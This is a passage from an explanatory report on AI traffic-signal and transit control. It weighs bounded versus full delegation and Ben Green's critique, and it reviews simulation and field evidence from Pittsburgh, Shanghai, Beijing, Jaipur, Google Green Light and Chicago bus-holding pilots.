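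These figures show that a city can get a good deal of improvement before it runs buses, taxis and signals as one system, though they don't measure what such a system might add. A controller needs freedom to move green time between streets as traffic changes, and on most days the useful range lies well inside the limits. The four greens calculated in the Webster example ran from 21 to 62 seconds. Shi's minimum of 10 seconds would affect none of them, and his maximum of 45 would affect only the longest. If 45 seconds proved too short for the avenue, an engineer could raise the maximum to 65 for that street without changing any other limit.

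Sometimes a limit does add delay. In the Surtrac example, serving the side street's three cars first caused 55 vehicle-seconds of delay, compared with 111 for letting the avenue's ten go first. Suppose someone presses the pedestrian button, and the side street, once green, must stay green for 20 seconds. Serving the side street first would then make each of the avenue's cars wait 18 seconds and raise the total delay to 195 vehicle-seconds. The scheduler would keep the avenue green instead, for a total of 111. On paper, the limit has added 56 vehicle-seconds of delay. But the 55-vehicle-second schedule gave the side street only six seconds of green, which is too short for anyone to walk across the avenue.

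The ambulance is a harder case, because it can't wait for an engineer to review a recommendation. People who favour bounded control can answer that city officials could approve a standing rule in advance. The rule would let the software clear the route when the emergency dispatch centre declares a call, but require it to let any pedestrian crossing already under way finish and to return the junctions to normal afterwards. Tram priority in SCATS already works similarly.

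Standing rules help only with situations that someone has foreseen. If a burst water main closes an avenue on the evening of a football match, the best response might combine diverted buses, altered signals and extra taxis in a way that no rule covers. A bounded system would need approval, and the person who could give it may be hard to reach on a Saturday night. Review is slow even on an ordinary day. At three recommendations a week, each for one junction, engineers would need more than eight years to cover 1,300 lights, and the first timings would be out of date long before they finished. To keep a large network up to date, a city that uses the software only for advice would have to hire more engineers or let the software make small changes without approval.

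How much control to hand over therefore depends on the kind of decision. Adding a few seconds of green within tested limits is easy to reverse and affects one junction for one cycle. Cancelling a bus service at short notice can leave people stranded, and that can't be undone later. Under bounded control, a city could let the software adjust signals on its own but leave cancellations to a dispatcher. This approach is much less appealing if the limits are so wide that they never apply, or if the dispatcher approves every request because there is no time to read it.

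Both totals in the calculation with the pedestrian button also leave out the pedestrian's wait for a walk signal, which is 37 seconds if the avenue goes first.

### Against delegation: signal timing as a political choice

Ben Green objects to omissions of this kind, and his best-known example is an intersection in Boston. Researchers at MIT's Senseable City Lab simulated the crossing of Massachusetts and Columbus avenues with self-driving cars and no traffic lights. Each car reserves a slot and adjusts its speed to arrive when the slot is free, so streams of cars pass through each other without stopping. Carlo Ratti, the lab's director, told MIT News that intersections are the crucial point of urban traffic and that solving them would benefit the whole system.

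The real intersection is in the South End, a neighbourhood with crosswalks, bike lanes and shops that people walk to. Harvard Magazine's *Cities Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (2019) quotes Green as writing that the simulation has "one important thing missing": people. If the city built the intersection as modelled, there would be no gap in the traffic for anyone to cross. In a talk at Harvard Law School, he said more broadly that a model that treats a place in the abstract leaves out cyclists, pedestrians and social conditions, such as homelessness, that affect how people use the street.

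Other critics had noticed the same thing. CityLab's *These Futuristic Driverless Car Intersections Forgot About Pedestrians and Cyclists* (2015) warned cities against undoing their progress on streets designed for people. Ratti had described an intersection as two flows of traffic competing for the same space. The design writer Lloyd Alter replied on Authory (2018) that there are as many as six or eight flows when cyclists, pedestrians, wheelchair users and delivery riders are included.

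*Efficient Intersection Control for Minimally Guided Vehicles* (2017) concedes that a scheme of this type cannot accommodate people who cross on foot or by bike. It suggests either a separate signal for them, which would interrupt the cars and reduce the gain, or overpasses and underpasses where many people walk. Streetsblog USA (2012), a site that campaigns for safer streets, lists awkward bridges over wide roads among the results of 50 years of optimising car traffic, along with longer waits at crosswalks and buttons that people must press to get a walk signal.

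The MIT junction is an extreme case, and none of the signal controllers in the previous section would abolish crossings. Surtrac and Shi's filter both guarantee time to walk, but they treat that time as a constraint while minimising vehicles' delay. Waits of 37 and 90 seconds both satisfy a rule about how long the walk signal must last, so the software does not favour the shorter wait.

Better models can fix part of this. *Modeling self-organizing traffic lights with elementary cellular automata* (2009) left pedestrians out but called including them a necessary step before anyone used the method. A person needs about 20 seconds to cross, and the lights could switch faster than that. *Towards Mode-Balanced Intersection Control* (2026) calculates when each cyclist within communication range will arrive and advises riders on their speed so that they can cross on green. So it is no longer true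 that all these models ignore people outside cars.

Green's deeper argument holds even with the improvement, because somebody must still decide how much each person's time counts. Suppose that delaying a walk signal by 20 seconds saves 12 cars a 30-second stop each, while 15 people wait on the kerb. With one person per car, the drivers save 360 seconds and the pedestrians lose 300, so a controller that counts everyone equally delays the signal. If the city counts a pedestrian's wait double, because people on foot stand in the rain and are more likely to cross on red, the loss becomes 600 and the controller lets them go. Detectors can measure the number of cars and pedestrians and how long they wait, but not how much each person's wait should count. In most systems an engineer or a vendor has already chosen that weight, and residents waiting at a long red light can't see what it is.

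In *The Smart Enough City* (MIT Press, 2019), Green uses the term "tech goggles" for the habit of seeing social problems as technical ones with a best solution. He compares it to German forestry around 1800, when officials who wanted more timber cleared mixed woodland and planted even rows of trees. Wood production soared, then fell severely after one or two generations of trees, because the plants and animals the foresters had removed as useless had kept the soil fertile. Green finds a closer parallel in the 1920s and 1930s, when carmakers and engineers used "scientific" methods to redesign American streets for speed and pushed bicycles, pedestrians and playing children off them.

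The forest example illustrates a risk but does not prove that adaptive signals will harm a city. Signal timings are also far easier to reverse than a felled forest or a widened road. An engineer who finds that a new timing keeps schoolchildren waiting too long can change it the same afternoon, as long as they have access to the setting.

The other half of the argument is about vendors and access to that setting. Green writes that many smart cities run on opaque, proprietary algorithms that companies developed without public input. If a vendor treats the weights as a trade secret, the council cannot debate them. Leaving the vendor may also be difficult. After five years with an AI controller, a city's fallback plans may be badly out of date, and the engineers who knew how to write new ones may have retired. The vendor would know this and could use it to negotiate better terms when the contract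 came up for renewal.

A 2023 paper from LSE is less pessimistic about Chinese city brains abroad. It argues that the cities buying them have a moderate amount of agency, since they choose to buy and can replace equipment they dislike with a non-Chinese equivalent. Replacement is plausible for cameras and servers, but less so for years of traffic data in a vendor's format or skills that staff no longer practise.

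Green thinks a city should agree on what it wants from its streets before it chooses tools. He proposes a "limited tech test", in which the city asks whether a result would still be worth having if it could get it without the new technology. A longer walk signal outside a hospital passes easily, and an engineer can provide it without any AI. A faster trip across a district for cars alone might not pass, and then better software would not strengthen the case for it. Green does not want cities to reject technology, and the tools they choose could well include an AI controller working towards goals the council has set.

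Boston, one of Green's main examples, shows how close his view can come to bounded control. City staff, tired of vendors who promised to solve every problem with one product, published a playbook in 2016 that told companies, "Don't worship efficiency." Nine years later the city was taking signal-timing advice from Google, with its own engineers checking each recommendation. To meet Green's critique, the engineers would have to check how long pedestrians wait under the new timing, as well as whether it is safe and moves more cars. An elected official would then have to decide whether that wait is acceptable.

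### The four questions in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that trials and records can supply. Four questions matter most, and the answers would strengthen some of the three views and weaken others.

1. **Are the gains real?** Alibaba's case depends on improvements that persist on ordinary streets, measured by someone other than the vendor and compared with up-to-date fixed plans. If fresh plans deliver most of the saving, a city has little reason to hand over whole services. Large gains that appear only when one system runs signals, buses and taxis together would be strong evidence for full delegation.

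2. **Does the system fail safely?** Bounded control has the most at stake here. Its supporters rely on limits that hold, a fallback that keeps traffic moving and staff who can take over. If dispatchers approve whatever the screen proposes, or no longer know how to run the network by hand, their final authority exists only on paper.

3. **Whose time does it save?** A shorter average trip for cars can go with longer waits for bus passengers and people on foot, and faster roads may attract more cars. If everyone's waiting time falls, Green's objection narrows to how the city made the choice. If pedestrians wait longer so that drivers can save time, proof that traffic moves faster will not answer him.

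4. **Who answers for it?** After a crash or a month of missed buses, a resident needs to find an official who can explain the decision and change the rule behind it. Wang's unified system might make that easier by ending the division between departments, or harder by placing the decision inside a company's software. Much depends on whether the contract lets the city read the logs, set the weights and leave.

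## Do the gains in traffic flow hold on real streets?

The largest savings reported for learned controllers come from simulators, including every figure for CoLLMLight and competing methods. On real streets, cameras miss cars, signals respond late, and drivers pull away slowly in snow. City governments and vendors have begun to publish field results, but their baselines vary widely, and a 30% gain over signals that nobody has retimed for years can be less impressive than a 10% gain over well-timed ones.

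### What a learned controller loses outside its simulator

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured the causes of the sim-to-real gap one at a time. The researchers trained reinforcement-learning controllers in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real street. They used ten road networks with one to 16 signals each, modeled on streets in Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou. They first adjusted the simulated vehicles until the same controller's average travel times in the two simulators differed by no more than about 19 seconds. Then they changed one feature of SUMO at a time and recorded how much performance fell.

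The alterations fall into four groups:

- Observation: the controller receives worse readings, because of random errors, dead detectors or a detector that covers only the last few metres before the stop line.
- Action: the signal carries out a request late, or refuses it because the signal plan forbids that change of phase.
- Transition: vehicles move differently than they did in training, for example because of snow.
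- Reward: the city judges the controller on something its training left out, such as carbon emissions or near-crashes.

The team tested 33 settings and tried 18 methods meant to reduce the losses. They used two learned controllers: DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and PressLight, whose reward is based on max pressure. All four gaps made the controllers perform worse, and late actions did the most harm.

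Such losses can arise because every real detector has a limited range. Video detection reaches roughly 60 metres, and wire loops usually cover 35 at most. A queued car takes up about 7.5 metres, so a detector with a 50-metre range registers about seven cars. It gives the same reading whether seven cars are waiting or 20, so a controller that learned to serve the longer queue cannot tell which of the two is longer.

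The table gives average travel times in seconds in the second simulator. The learned controller is DQN, without any of the 18 methods.

| Network (signals) | Learned controller, full view | Learned controller, 50 m view | Max pressure, 50 m view | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe (1) | 151 | 189 | 149 | 198 |
| Bullhead City (1) | 127 | 2,336 | 122 | 183 |
| Cologne (1) | 55 | 56 | 58 | 114 |
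| Ingolstadt (1) | 36 | 37 | 46 | 54 |
| Hangzhou (1) | 114 | 176 | 165 | 277 |
| Tempe (16) | 82 | 281 | 262 | 133 |
| Bullhead City (3) | 145 | 2,076 | 205 | 194 |
| Cologne (3) | 71 | 490 | 72 | 169 |
| Ingolstadt (7) | 83 | 124 | 80 | 107 |
| Hangzhou (16) | 359 | 1,083 | 470 | 559 |

The learned controller beat the fixed plan in all ten networks when it had a full view, but with a 50-metre view it lost in six, including all five with more than one signal. Max pressure lost to the fixed plan in only two. The fixed plan was easy to beat because it gave every phase 30 seconds regardless of traffic. The learned controller might have lost more often against timings from Webster's formula.

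The 2,336 seconds at the single Bullhead City junction is nearly 39 minutes. Only 99 vehicles got through in an hour, compared with about 1,370 when the controller used corrected readings. PressLight took 134 seconds at the same junction, but it jammed the three-signal Bullhead City network as badly as DQN did. Al Rafi and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the collapse might occur on a different network if the controllers were retrained. A city would still face that risk, because it would install one trained controller rather than the average of many.

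The corrected readings came from a method that estimates the true traffic from the partial data. It cut the travel time at that junction from 2,336 to 129 seconds, but raised travel time in the 16-signal Tempe network from 281 to 380 seconds with the same 50-metre view. Another approach, domain randomization, trains the controller under randomly varied faults so that it learns to handle them. This cut the travel time at the single Tempe junction from 900 to 160 seconds when detectors covered only 10 metres, but raised travel time at the quiet Ingolstadt junction from 36 to 154 seconds with a 100-metre view.

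Dead detectors are common on real roads. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter sent no data and the rest lost 29% of their measurements on average. In the benchmark, a dead detector reads zero, so a full lane looks empty. This can ruin a simple rule as well as a learned one. In the three-signal Cologne network, a 5% chance of failure for each detector raised the time under max pressure, a simple rule, to 1,257 seconds, because a lane that always reads zero may never have enough pressure to get a green light. The learned controller took 144 seconds there, and the fixed plan, which uses no detectors, took 169.

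Methods meant to correct for differences from training conditions sometimes made the controller slower. At the single Tempe junction, when each detector had a 50% chance of not working, the uncorrected controller was only 12 seconds slower than in training. With the six correction methods, it was between 90 and 342 seconds slower.

### Late signals, forbidden phases and the wrong goal

Many signals show drivers a countdown, and a requested change takes effect only when the countdown ends. The controllers in the benchmark made a decision every 10 seconds, but the delay ranged from 20 to 60 seconds, so two to six requests were always waiting. Suppose 12 cars are standing on the avenue and the controller requests a green for them. The queue remains until the green arrives, so the controller keeps requesting it. The avenue may then stay green long after the 12 cars have left.

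Two methods, Delayed-Q and PRLight, removed most of this loss by predicting what traffic would be like when the request took effect and choosing a phase to suit it. They worked even when the actual delay was 60 seconds and they assumed 20. A third method was trained under the same delay but chose phases from current readings, without a forecast, and it recovered little of the loss.

Real American signal plans also forbid many phase changes, so a signal may not carry out the controller's request. In some settings, the rules excluded roughly 43% of the changes that the controller could have requested in training. The resulting losses were among the smallest of any setting, and they shrank further when a filter replaced each forbidden request with the controller's highest-ranked legal choice. The test covered only the four networks in Tempe and Bullhead City, but it supports the argument for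 bounded control, that a limit causes little loss when the software picks the best option within it.

In the snow setting, vehicles accelerated at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, so fewer of them cleared the junction during each green light. Four of the five methods for handling changed driving recovered about the same amount of the loss, and the fifth recovered almost nothing. None of the five helped in every network.

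The reward gap was even harder to close. A controller trained in a simulator that doesn't count near-crashes has no reason to avoid them, even if the city cares about them. Of three methods tested, only one did better than leaving the controller unchanged. It estimated the city's priorities from test runs and retrained the controller to match them. Part of its advantage came from always being able to fall back on the original controller.

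The team also had trouble defining a goal. Their first measure of fairness compared how many vehicles each approach had served, and total gridlock scored well because every approach served equally few. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time. A city that writes a fairness target into a contract could make the same mistake and discover it only after the system is controlling real traffic.

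The "real" world in this study is a second simulator without pedestrians, so we can't use these figures to predict how many seconds a city would lose. Most settings also contain only one kind of fault, but a real junction can have dead detectors and snow at the same time. The scoring was generous too, because for most methods the team averaged the five best of up to 100 evaluation runs. The benchmark is better evidence of fragility, since a controller that jams a simulated junction when its view shrinks to 50 metres is not ready for a street where the cameras see only that far.

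### Surtrac's two evaluations in Pittsburgh

Surtrac computes its schedules from live detections and never trains in a simulator, so it avoids some of these losses. The US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* describes its first results, from a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in East Liberty. The developers timed test drives on the twelve busiest routes in March, with the old signals, and again in June, with Surtrac. Average travel time fell by 30% in the morning peak, 33% at midday, 23% in the afternoon peak and 18% in the evening. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, so lighter traffic cannot explain the improvement.

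The comparison has weaknesses, though. At midday, when the gain was largest, the old signals ran in free mode, in which each junction responds to its own detectors without coordinating with its neighbours. Ordinary coordination might have delivered part of that gain. The routes that got slower were mostly those the old peak-hour plans had favoured, so Surtrac moved some delay from one group of drivers to another. The comparison also left out drivers who used routes other than the ones measured.

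A later evaluation covered 23 junctions along Baum Boulevard and Centre Avenue. Evaluators collected data on the main and cross streets with Surtrac on and off. They used GPS-equipped cars and six months of speed data from INRIX, a company that sells traffic data.

The results were positive but mixed. Drivers made significantly fewer stops along the corridor, their trips became more predictable, and they braked and accelerated less sharply. Westbound travel times improved in the morning and afternoon peaks. Speeds on Baum rose significantly eastbound at midday and westbound in both peaks. On Centre, westbound speeds rose in both peaks but fell significantly at midday.

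The pilot did best at midday, but another street had a significant midday slowdown, so a percentage gain measured in one district may not hold in the next. The slowdown does not prove that the software made a mistake. A scheduler that minimises total delay will sometimes slow one direction to save more time elsewhere, and that may be a fair trade. Drivers on Centre Avenue would still want to know about the slowdown, which a single average for the whole system would not show.

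An on/off trial leaves far less room for other explanations than a comparison of March with June, when the weather and the mix of trips may differ. But the result still depends on the signal timings used while Surtrac is off. If engineers have neglected those timings since the AI controller arrived, any measured gain is only an improvement over a plan that nobody maintained.

### How a weak comparison inflates a gain

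Replacing neglected timings can produce a large gain on its own. Under the stale plan in the Webster example, the avenue's queue grows by about 17 vehicles per lane every hour. After a two-hour peak, about 33 vehicles per lane are left over, and the last driver waits an extra two minutes. An AI controller that gave the avenue enough green time would end this overflow and save drivers about a minute each on average, but so would an updated fixed plan. In a study that compares the AI controller only with the stale plan, the whole minute counts as a gain from the software.

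A pilot can also appear to reduce delay because the city chose its worst junctions. Suppose 20 junctions each have a long-run average delay of 60 seconds, but roadworks, weather and events move the monthly average between 50 and 70. The city installs an AI controller at the three that reached 70 last month. Next month they will probably be close to 60 again, a fall of 14%, even if the controller does nothing useful. This is called regression to the mean, and it is a danger because cities often run pilots where people complain most about traffic. A city can only estimate the controller's effect if it has data from many earlier months or from similar junctions that kept their old signals.

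Which routes a study measures matters just as much. If 1,000 drivers on an avenue each save 20 seconds while 600 on the cross streets each lose 15, the average saving is just under 7 seconds. A study that timed only the avenue would report 20 seconds. This can happen without bad faith, because the busiest road is the obvious place to send a test car.

Faster roads may also attract new traffic, which can use up part of a gain after the study has ended.

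### One junction in California and three in the Philippines

Newer field studies often compare traffic at a handful of junctions before and after installation. In San Anselmo, California, an AI controller took over the busiest intersection in Marin County, known as "The Hub", in August 2025. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a system that tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, runs up to ten short traffic simulations a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowed signal plans. Time spent in traffic at the junction fell by about 30%.

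According to the summary, the system also saved drivers a combined 91 hours, at an estimated cost to the city of 30 cents an hour. The summary does not give the period over which those hours were saved. If about 10,900 drivers used the junction each day, the saving would be a substantial 30 seconds per driver over one day, but only one second over a month. The summary also doesn't mention a similar junction nearby that could show whether traffic had eased across the county anyway. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the improvement if the city installed the controller at the county's busiest intersection after an unusually bad spell.

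Maureal and co-authors tested a simpler controller, TrafficEZ, at three junctions in El Salvador City in the Philippines. It runs on a small computer inside the signal cabinet and uses camera images to estimate how much traffic is waiting on each approach. It moves green time between the phases once per cycle, but never changes the cycle length, the clearance times or the pedestrian crossing times.

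With TrafficEZ, average delay per vehicle fell by 18% to 32% compared with an existing fixed plan that used the same 125-second cycle, and the busiest approaches handled roughly 50 to 200 more vehicles an hour. The result is encouraging for smaller cities and for bounded control, because TrafficEZ works within narrow limits, needs no central computer and keeps running when its network connection fails. But because the cycle length didn't change, every extra second of green for one street came from another, so drivers on a quiet approach may now wait longer even though the average delay fell.

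It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from adjusting the splits every cycle and how much from splits that were better than the old ones. TrafficEZ logs each change it makes, so the city could average those splits over a few weeks, program them as a fixed plan and measure the delay again. Any saving lost under the fixed plan would be the part that needs the AI controller.

### What police and city governments report

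The figures covering the most intersections come from the organisations that run the systems. At a press conference in January 2026, Shanghai's police said that an AI model at 360 intersections had increased average speeds by 12.9%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). They planned to extend it to 1,800 intersections by the end of October. A 12.9% increase in speed shortens a trip by about 11%, which is plausible if the signals were poorly timed before. But the announcement doesn't give the original speed or the months that the police compared.

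Its main example has little to do with signal timing. Near Changhai Hospital, the model identified a full hospital car park as the main cause of congestion. The city then introduced a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand. Traffic flow rose by 19.1%, and average speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 kilometres an hour. The model's diagnosis may have been valuable, but the extra lane carried the cars, and a city could have added it without changing any signals. If the police included junctions like this one in their average, part of the 12.9% comes from changes to the road.

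In Beijing's Haidian district, 19 junctions now have AI signals, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The software can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and adds 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. At 13 of the junctions, in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. The article gives no results for the other six.

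It compares the AI signals with conventional ones whose timing stays the same 24 hours a day. If the Sidaokou junctions really ran that way, they had only one timing plan, while the Federal Highway Administration recommends at least four per group. Adding more plans would have been a cheap improvement, and the 21% includes whatever gain they would have produced.

The Hindustan Times' *This Indian city plans to shift toward a fully AI-based traffic management* reports that officials in Jaipur, India, claimed "100% success" for a trial at one junction, Rambagh Circle. The traffic police and the company Data Core Infotech ran the trial for 39 days in June and July. More than 488,000 vehicles, or about 12,500 a day, passed through without manual control. That may be what the officials meant by success. If so, the trial is evidence that the system can run a junction for over a month without an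 officer stepping in, but not that it shortens trips.

The only evidence of time saved at Rambagh Circle is a figure of 8 to 45 seconds per lane. The number of vehicles in each lane is not given, so the busy lanes may have saved 8 seconds and the quiet ones 45, or the reverse. Jaipur now plans to equip 253 of its 423 junctions, but results from a single site do not show how the system performs when a queue from one junction blocks the next.

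### Tongzhou: two figures that do not match

Some claims can be checked with arithmetic alone. In Tongzhou, another Beijing district, AI signals raised average speed by 15.6% and cut average travel time on major roads by 32.5%, according to ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a summary from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Travel time is distance divided by speed. On the same roads, therefore:

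new travel time ÷ old travel time = 1 ÷ 1.156 = 0.865

That is a 13.5% reduction in travel time, or 81 seconds on a trip that used to take ten minutes. A 32.5% reduction would save 195 seconds on the same trip, but would require speeds to rise by 48%.

Changes in travel time and speed do not have to match exactly when they are averaged over several routes. In the morning peak of the Surtrac pilot, travel time fell by 30%, which implies a 43% rise in speed, but the reported rise was 34%. Over the whole pilot, travel time fell by 26%, which implies a 35% rise in speed, close to the reported 34%. In Tongzhou, the implied rise is three times the reported one, which is too large a gap to attribute to averaging without more information. The speed figure may cover the whole district and the travel time figure only a few main roads, or the two may cover different hours.

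Another possible explanation is that in peak hours the system diverts traffic around the edge of the area, as well as coordinating the signals inside it. Drivers on the detour may travel further, and a study of the main roads would miss their extra minutes. Before the project, the district had isolated signals with fixed timings, so ordinary coordination might also account for some of the gain. A city using these results should plan with the 13.5% figure until someone publishes which roads and hours each number covers. ITU lists incomplete and inaccurate data among the project's remaining problems.

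### Traffic-R1: six weeks against human operators

The developers of Traffic-R1 ran a more careful test of their language model. The test covered ten junctions, 600 to 800 metres apart, in the commercial centre of a large Chinese city, which serve more than 55,000 vehicles a day. For six weeks, control of the signals alternated weekly between the model and human operators. The team recorded queues on weekdays between 4 p.m. and 7:30 p.m., excluding public holidays.

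*Traffic-R1* reports in its appendix that the average queue fell by 9.3%, from 34.5 under manual control to 31.3 with the model. The maximum queue fell by 4.4%, from 50.3 to 48.1. The abstract gives a more conservative figure of over 5%.

Alternating the weeks guards well against slow changes such as the start of a school term, but three weeks on each side is very little data. If the average queue normally varies by 10% from one week to the next, two three-week averages can easily differ by 8% by chance, which is almost the entire 9.3% gain. If it varies by only 3%, a gain of that size is convincing. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

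The language model in the trial, Traffic-R1, also had only indirect or supervised control of the lights. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows from the past 30 days. Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a timing plan, which experts at the traffic authority review and approve before use. The model adjusts signals live only during incidents, under supervision. Its developers write that safety and regulatory requirements make direct online control infeasible.

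The 9.3% gain is therefore mainly evidence for using AI to advise operators. It suggests that a city can shorten queues while a person still approves every routine plan. The operators' daily work also fell from more than two hours to a little over half an hour. But the comparison was with manual control, so it doesn't show how the plans would perform against an adaptive system such as SCOOT.

The gains look much bigger in simulation, where the model chose each phase itself. Average travel time was 21% to 44% shorter than with a fixed plan, depending on the dataset. The street trial measured queues instead and had a different baseline, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the gap between simulation and real streets. It is still a good reason for a city not to plan on a 40% cut in travel time.

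In the simulations reported in *Traffic-R1*, Advanced-CoLight, a reinforcement-learning controller trained on the test networks, has shorter travel times than the paper's own model in three of the five datasets, although the paper claims that its model outperforms even such controllers. In one of the Jinan datasets, Advanced-CoLight averages 247 seconds and Traffic-R1 averages 270. Without training on the test network, Advanced-CoLight averaged 347 seconds there, 100 seconds longer, so a city comparing the two should first train Advanced-CoLight on its own streets.

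### Green Light and the price of a fair comparison

Google's Green Light, which also only gives advice, has spread faster than most of these systems. By May 2025 it was running in 18 cities and covered 114 intersections in Boston, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). About 20 cities were taking part by the summer of 2026, when Vancouver joined.

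Google Research's *Green Light* cites a "potential for up to 30% reduction in stops" and a 10% reduction in greenhouse gas emissions. The 30% figure is a maximum, so the average could be much lower. If stops fell by 5% at 19 junctions and by 30% at a twentieth, the claim would be accurate, but the average reduction would be just over 6%. Popular Science noted in 2023 that Google had not published official numbers behind the claim. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) repeated Google's percentages.

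Accounts from the cities are favourable but vague. Seattle tried Green Light at five intersections, and Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes traffic on some streets there as running a little more smoothly. A spokeswoman for the city's transportation department called the experience positive and praised the "concrete, actionable recommendations", according to heise online's *Traffic control*. It is a good sign that engineers find the advice useful, but their approval does not establish how many stops it prevents. Google also provides the dashboard on which city staff follow the results, so a city that wants an independent figure would have to collect its own data, for example from the detectors it already has.

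There is no reliable figure for Green Light's own gains, but it still affects what cities should expect of more ambitious systems. Google says engineers can apply a recommendation in as little as five minutes with existing equipment. If replacing a stale plan is that easy, an AI controller that costs more and has more authority should have to outperform the updated plan rather than the stale one. SCOOT saved clearly less against fresh plans than against old ones. The gains in El Salvador City and Haidian were both measured against fixed timings, and it is unclear how much would remain against an updated plan.

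## Do AI systems improve buses, trains and deliveries?

Transit operators care about even spacing as well as speed, because smoother traffic does little for someone at a bus stop if two buses have just left together and the next is ten minutes away. Trials of AI tools that space buses, order trains and turn lights green for approaching buses have mostly found improvements. Most of the trials were short, though, and in nearly all of them a person or a fixed rule made the final decision.

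### Why buses bunch

Suppose two passengers a minute arrive at every stop and each takes 3 seconds to board. A bus that is 60 seconds late finds two extra passengers, who take 6 seconds to board, so it leaves 66 seconds late. At the next stop slightly more than two extra people are waiting, and it leaves about 73 seconds late. Its lateness grows by 10% a stop:

lateness after n stops = 60 × 1.1ⁿ

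After ten stops, the bus is about 156 seconds late. This assumes the bus ahead stays on time and the timetable has no recovery time, the spare minutes in which a late bus can catch up.

The bus behind gains time in the same way. It reaches each stop sooner after the late bus has left, so fewer people are waiting. After ten stops it is about 141 seconds early, and the gap between the two buses has shrunk by 297 seconds. If buses on the route run every five minutes, the second has caught up with the first.

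Bunching makes passengers wait longer even when the same number of buses run. For people who turn up at random, and buses with room for everyone, the average wait is:

wait = (H / 2) × (1 + (σ / H)²)

H is the average headway, or gap between buses, and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how uneven they are. If a bus comes exactly every 6 minutes, people wait 3 minutes on average. If the gaps alternate between 1 and 11 minutes, σ is 5 minutes and the average wait is 5.1 minutes.

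### What it costs to hold a bus

When dispatchers hold the bus in front of a late one, a simple rule can set the length of the hold:

hold = (gap behind − gap ahead) / 2

If the gap behind is no longer than the gap ahead, the bus leaves at once. Suppose a bus is 4 minutes behind the one in front and 8 minutes ahead of the late bus. Holding it for 2 minutes makes both gaps 6 minutes. If 24 passengers arrive at each later stop during those 12 minutes, the hold cuts their combined wait there from 80 minutes to 72.

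Achieving that saving delays the people already aboard. If there are 30 of them, they lose 60 minutes in total, and the hold is worthwhile only if the better spacing lasts for eight stops. With five people aboard, two stops are enough. Holding therefore delays fewer people near the start of a route, where buses are emptier, but the simple rule doesn't account for how many people are aboard.

### Chicago's learned holding advice

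A learning controller can include those passengers in its reward. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, describe two pilots in Chicago that they believe were the first live use of reinforcement learning to control buses. They trained the controller in a simulator based on records of real trips and passengers. It receives the gaps ahead of and behind a bus, the bus's position on the route, and estimates of how many people are aboard and boarding. It then chooses how long to hold the bus, in steps of 30 seconds. The reward weighs the waiting time a hold saves against the waiting and riding time it adds.

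In both pilots, an app showed the recommended hold to a supervisor, who told the driver. Fixed limits prevented the software from recommending a hold for a bus that was already more than five minutes late. The system also calculated a hold with the simple rule, in case the learned recommendation looked wrong.

On Route 81, the pilot ran at one terminal for a week in October 2022, when 15% to 25% of daily trips were cancelled because drivers were absent. On Route 66, it ran at three stops along the route for two weeks in November 2023. The team compared each pilot with the two weeks before it.

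| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before | 7.25 min | 8.28 min | 5.13 min |
| Average wait during pilot | 6.62 min | 6.63 min | 4.83 min |
| Change in wait | −8.7% | −19.9% | −5.8% |
| Trips per day, before and during | 20.7 and 21.2 | 20.9 and 22.2 | 43.3 and 41.7 |

The biggest improvement, on Route 81, is the least certain. The route had 6% more afternoon trips during the pilot, which alone would shorten waits by about 6% if they stayed as unevenly spaced as before. The agency had also assigned an extra supervisor to the route, and the team had noticed beforehand that the afternoon supervisor managed departures less effectively than the morning one.

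The 18 seconds saved on Route 66 are more convincing because the route ran fewer trips during the pilot. Waits were the same or longer at stops before the holding points and shorter after them, as one would expect if the holds caused the improvement. Crowding on the fullest buses also eased slightly. But nobody had been holding buses there before, so a supervisor using the simple rule might have done as well. Neither pilot isolated what the learned controller added beyond that rule. The team also did not report how much time passengers spent sitting on held buses, which is the method's main drawback.

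### Drivers who leave when they choose

On Route 81, supervisors gave new departure times for 80 of 158 trips. Drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time on 28 of those 80 (35%), or 18% of all trips. Drivers who missed that window may still have left closer to the instructed time than they otherwise would have, but compliance this low makes it harder to credit the software with the whole 20% cut in afternoon waits.

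Drivers complied less when the instruction differed more from the timetable. The agency had told them it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot, but old habits may have persisted. Some also believed a late start would cut into their break at the end of the trip. On Route 66, where a supervisor met the driver at the stop, compliance rose to 57%. Some of those stops are just before a traffic light, which gives drivers a reason to leave early to avoid another red light.

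In training, the simulated drivers always carried out between 50% and 100% of a hold. Real drivers sometimes ignored the instruction, so the simulation differed from reality in driver behavior as well as in traffic. Rodriguez and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which holding kept 88% of its benefit when every driver had a 50% chance of complying, but the benefit dropped sharply when the same vehicles never complied. In Chicago, the drivers who ignored instructions had more years of service on average, which suggests that non-compliance was not random. A city that wants these gains may have to change its rules on breaks and punctuality before it improves the software.

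### Deutsche Bahn's advice to train dispatchers

Trains can overtake each other only at certain places, so the order in which they enter a shared track matters. A fast train that follows a slow one onto a long stretch without passing places loses time all the way along. DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs Germany's main rail network, has been piloting ADA-PMB, a tool for decisions about train order, since 2020.

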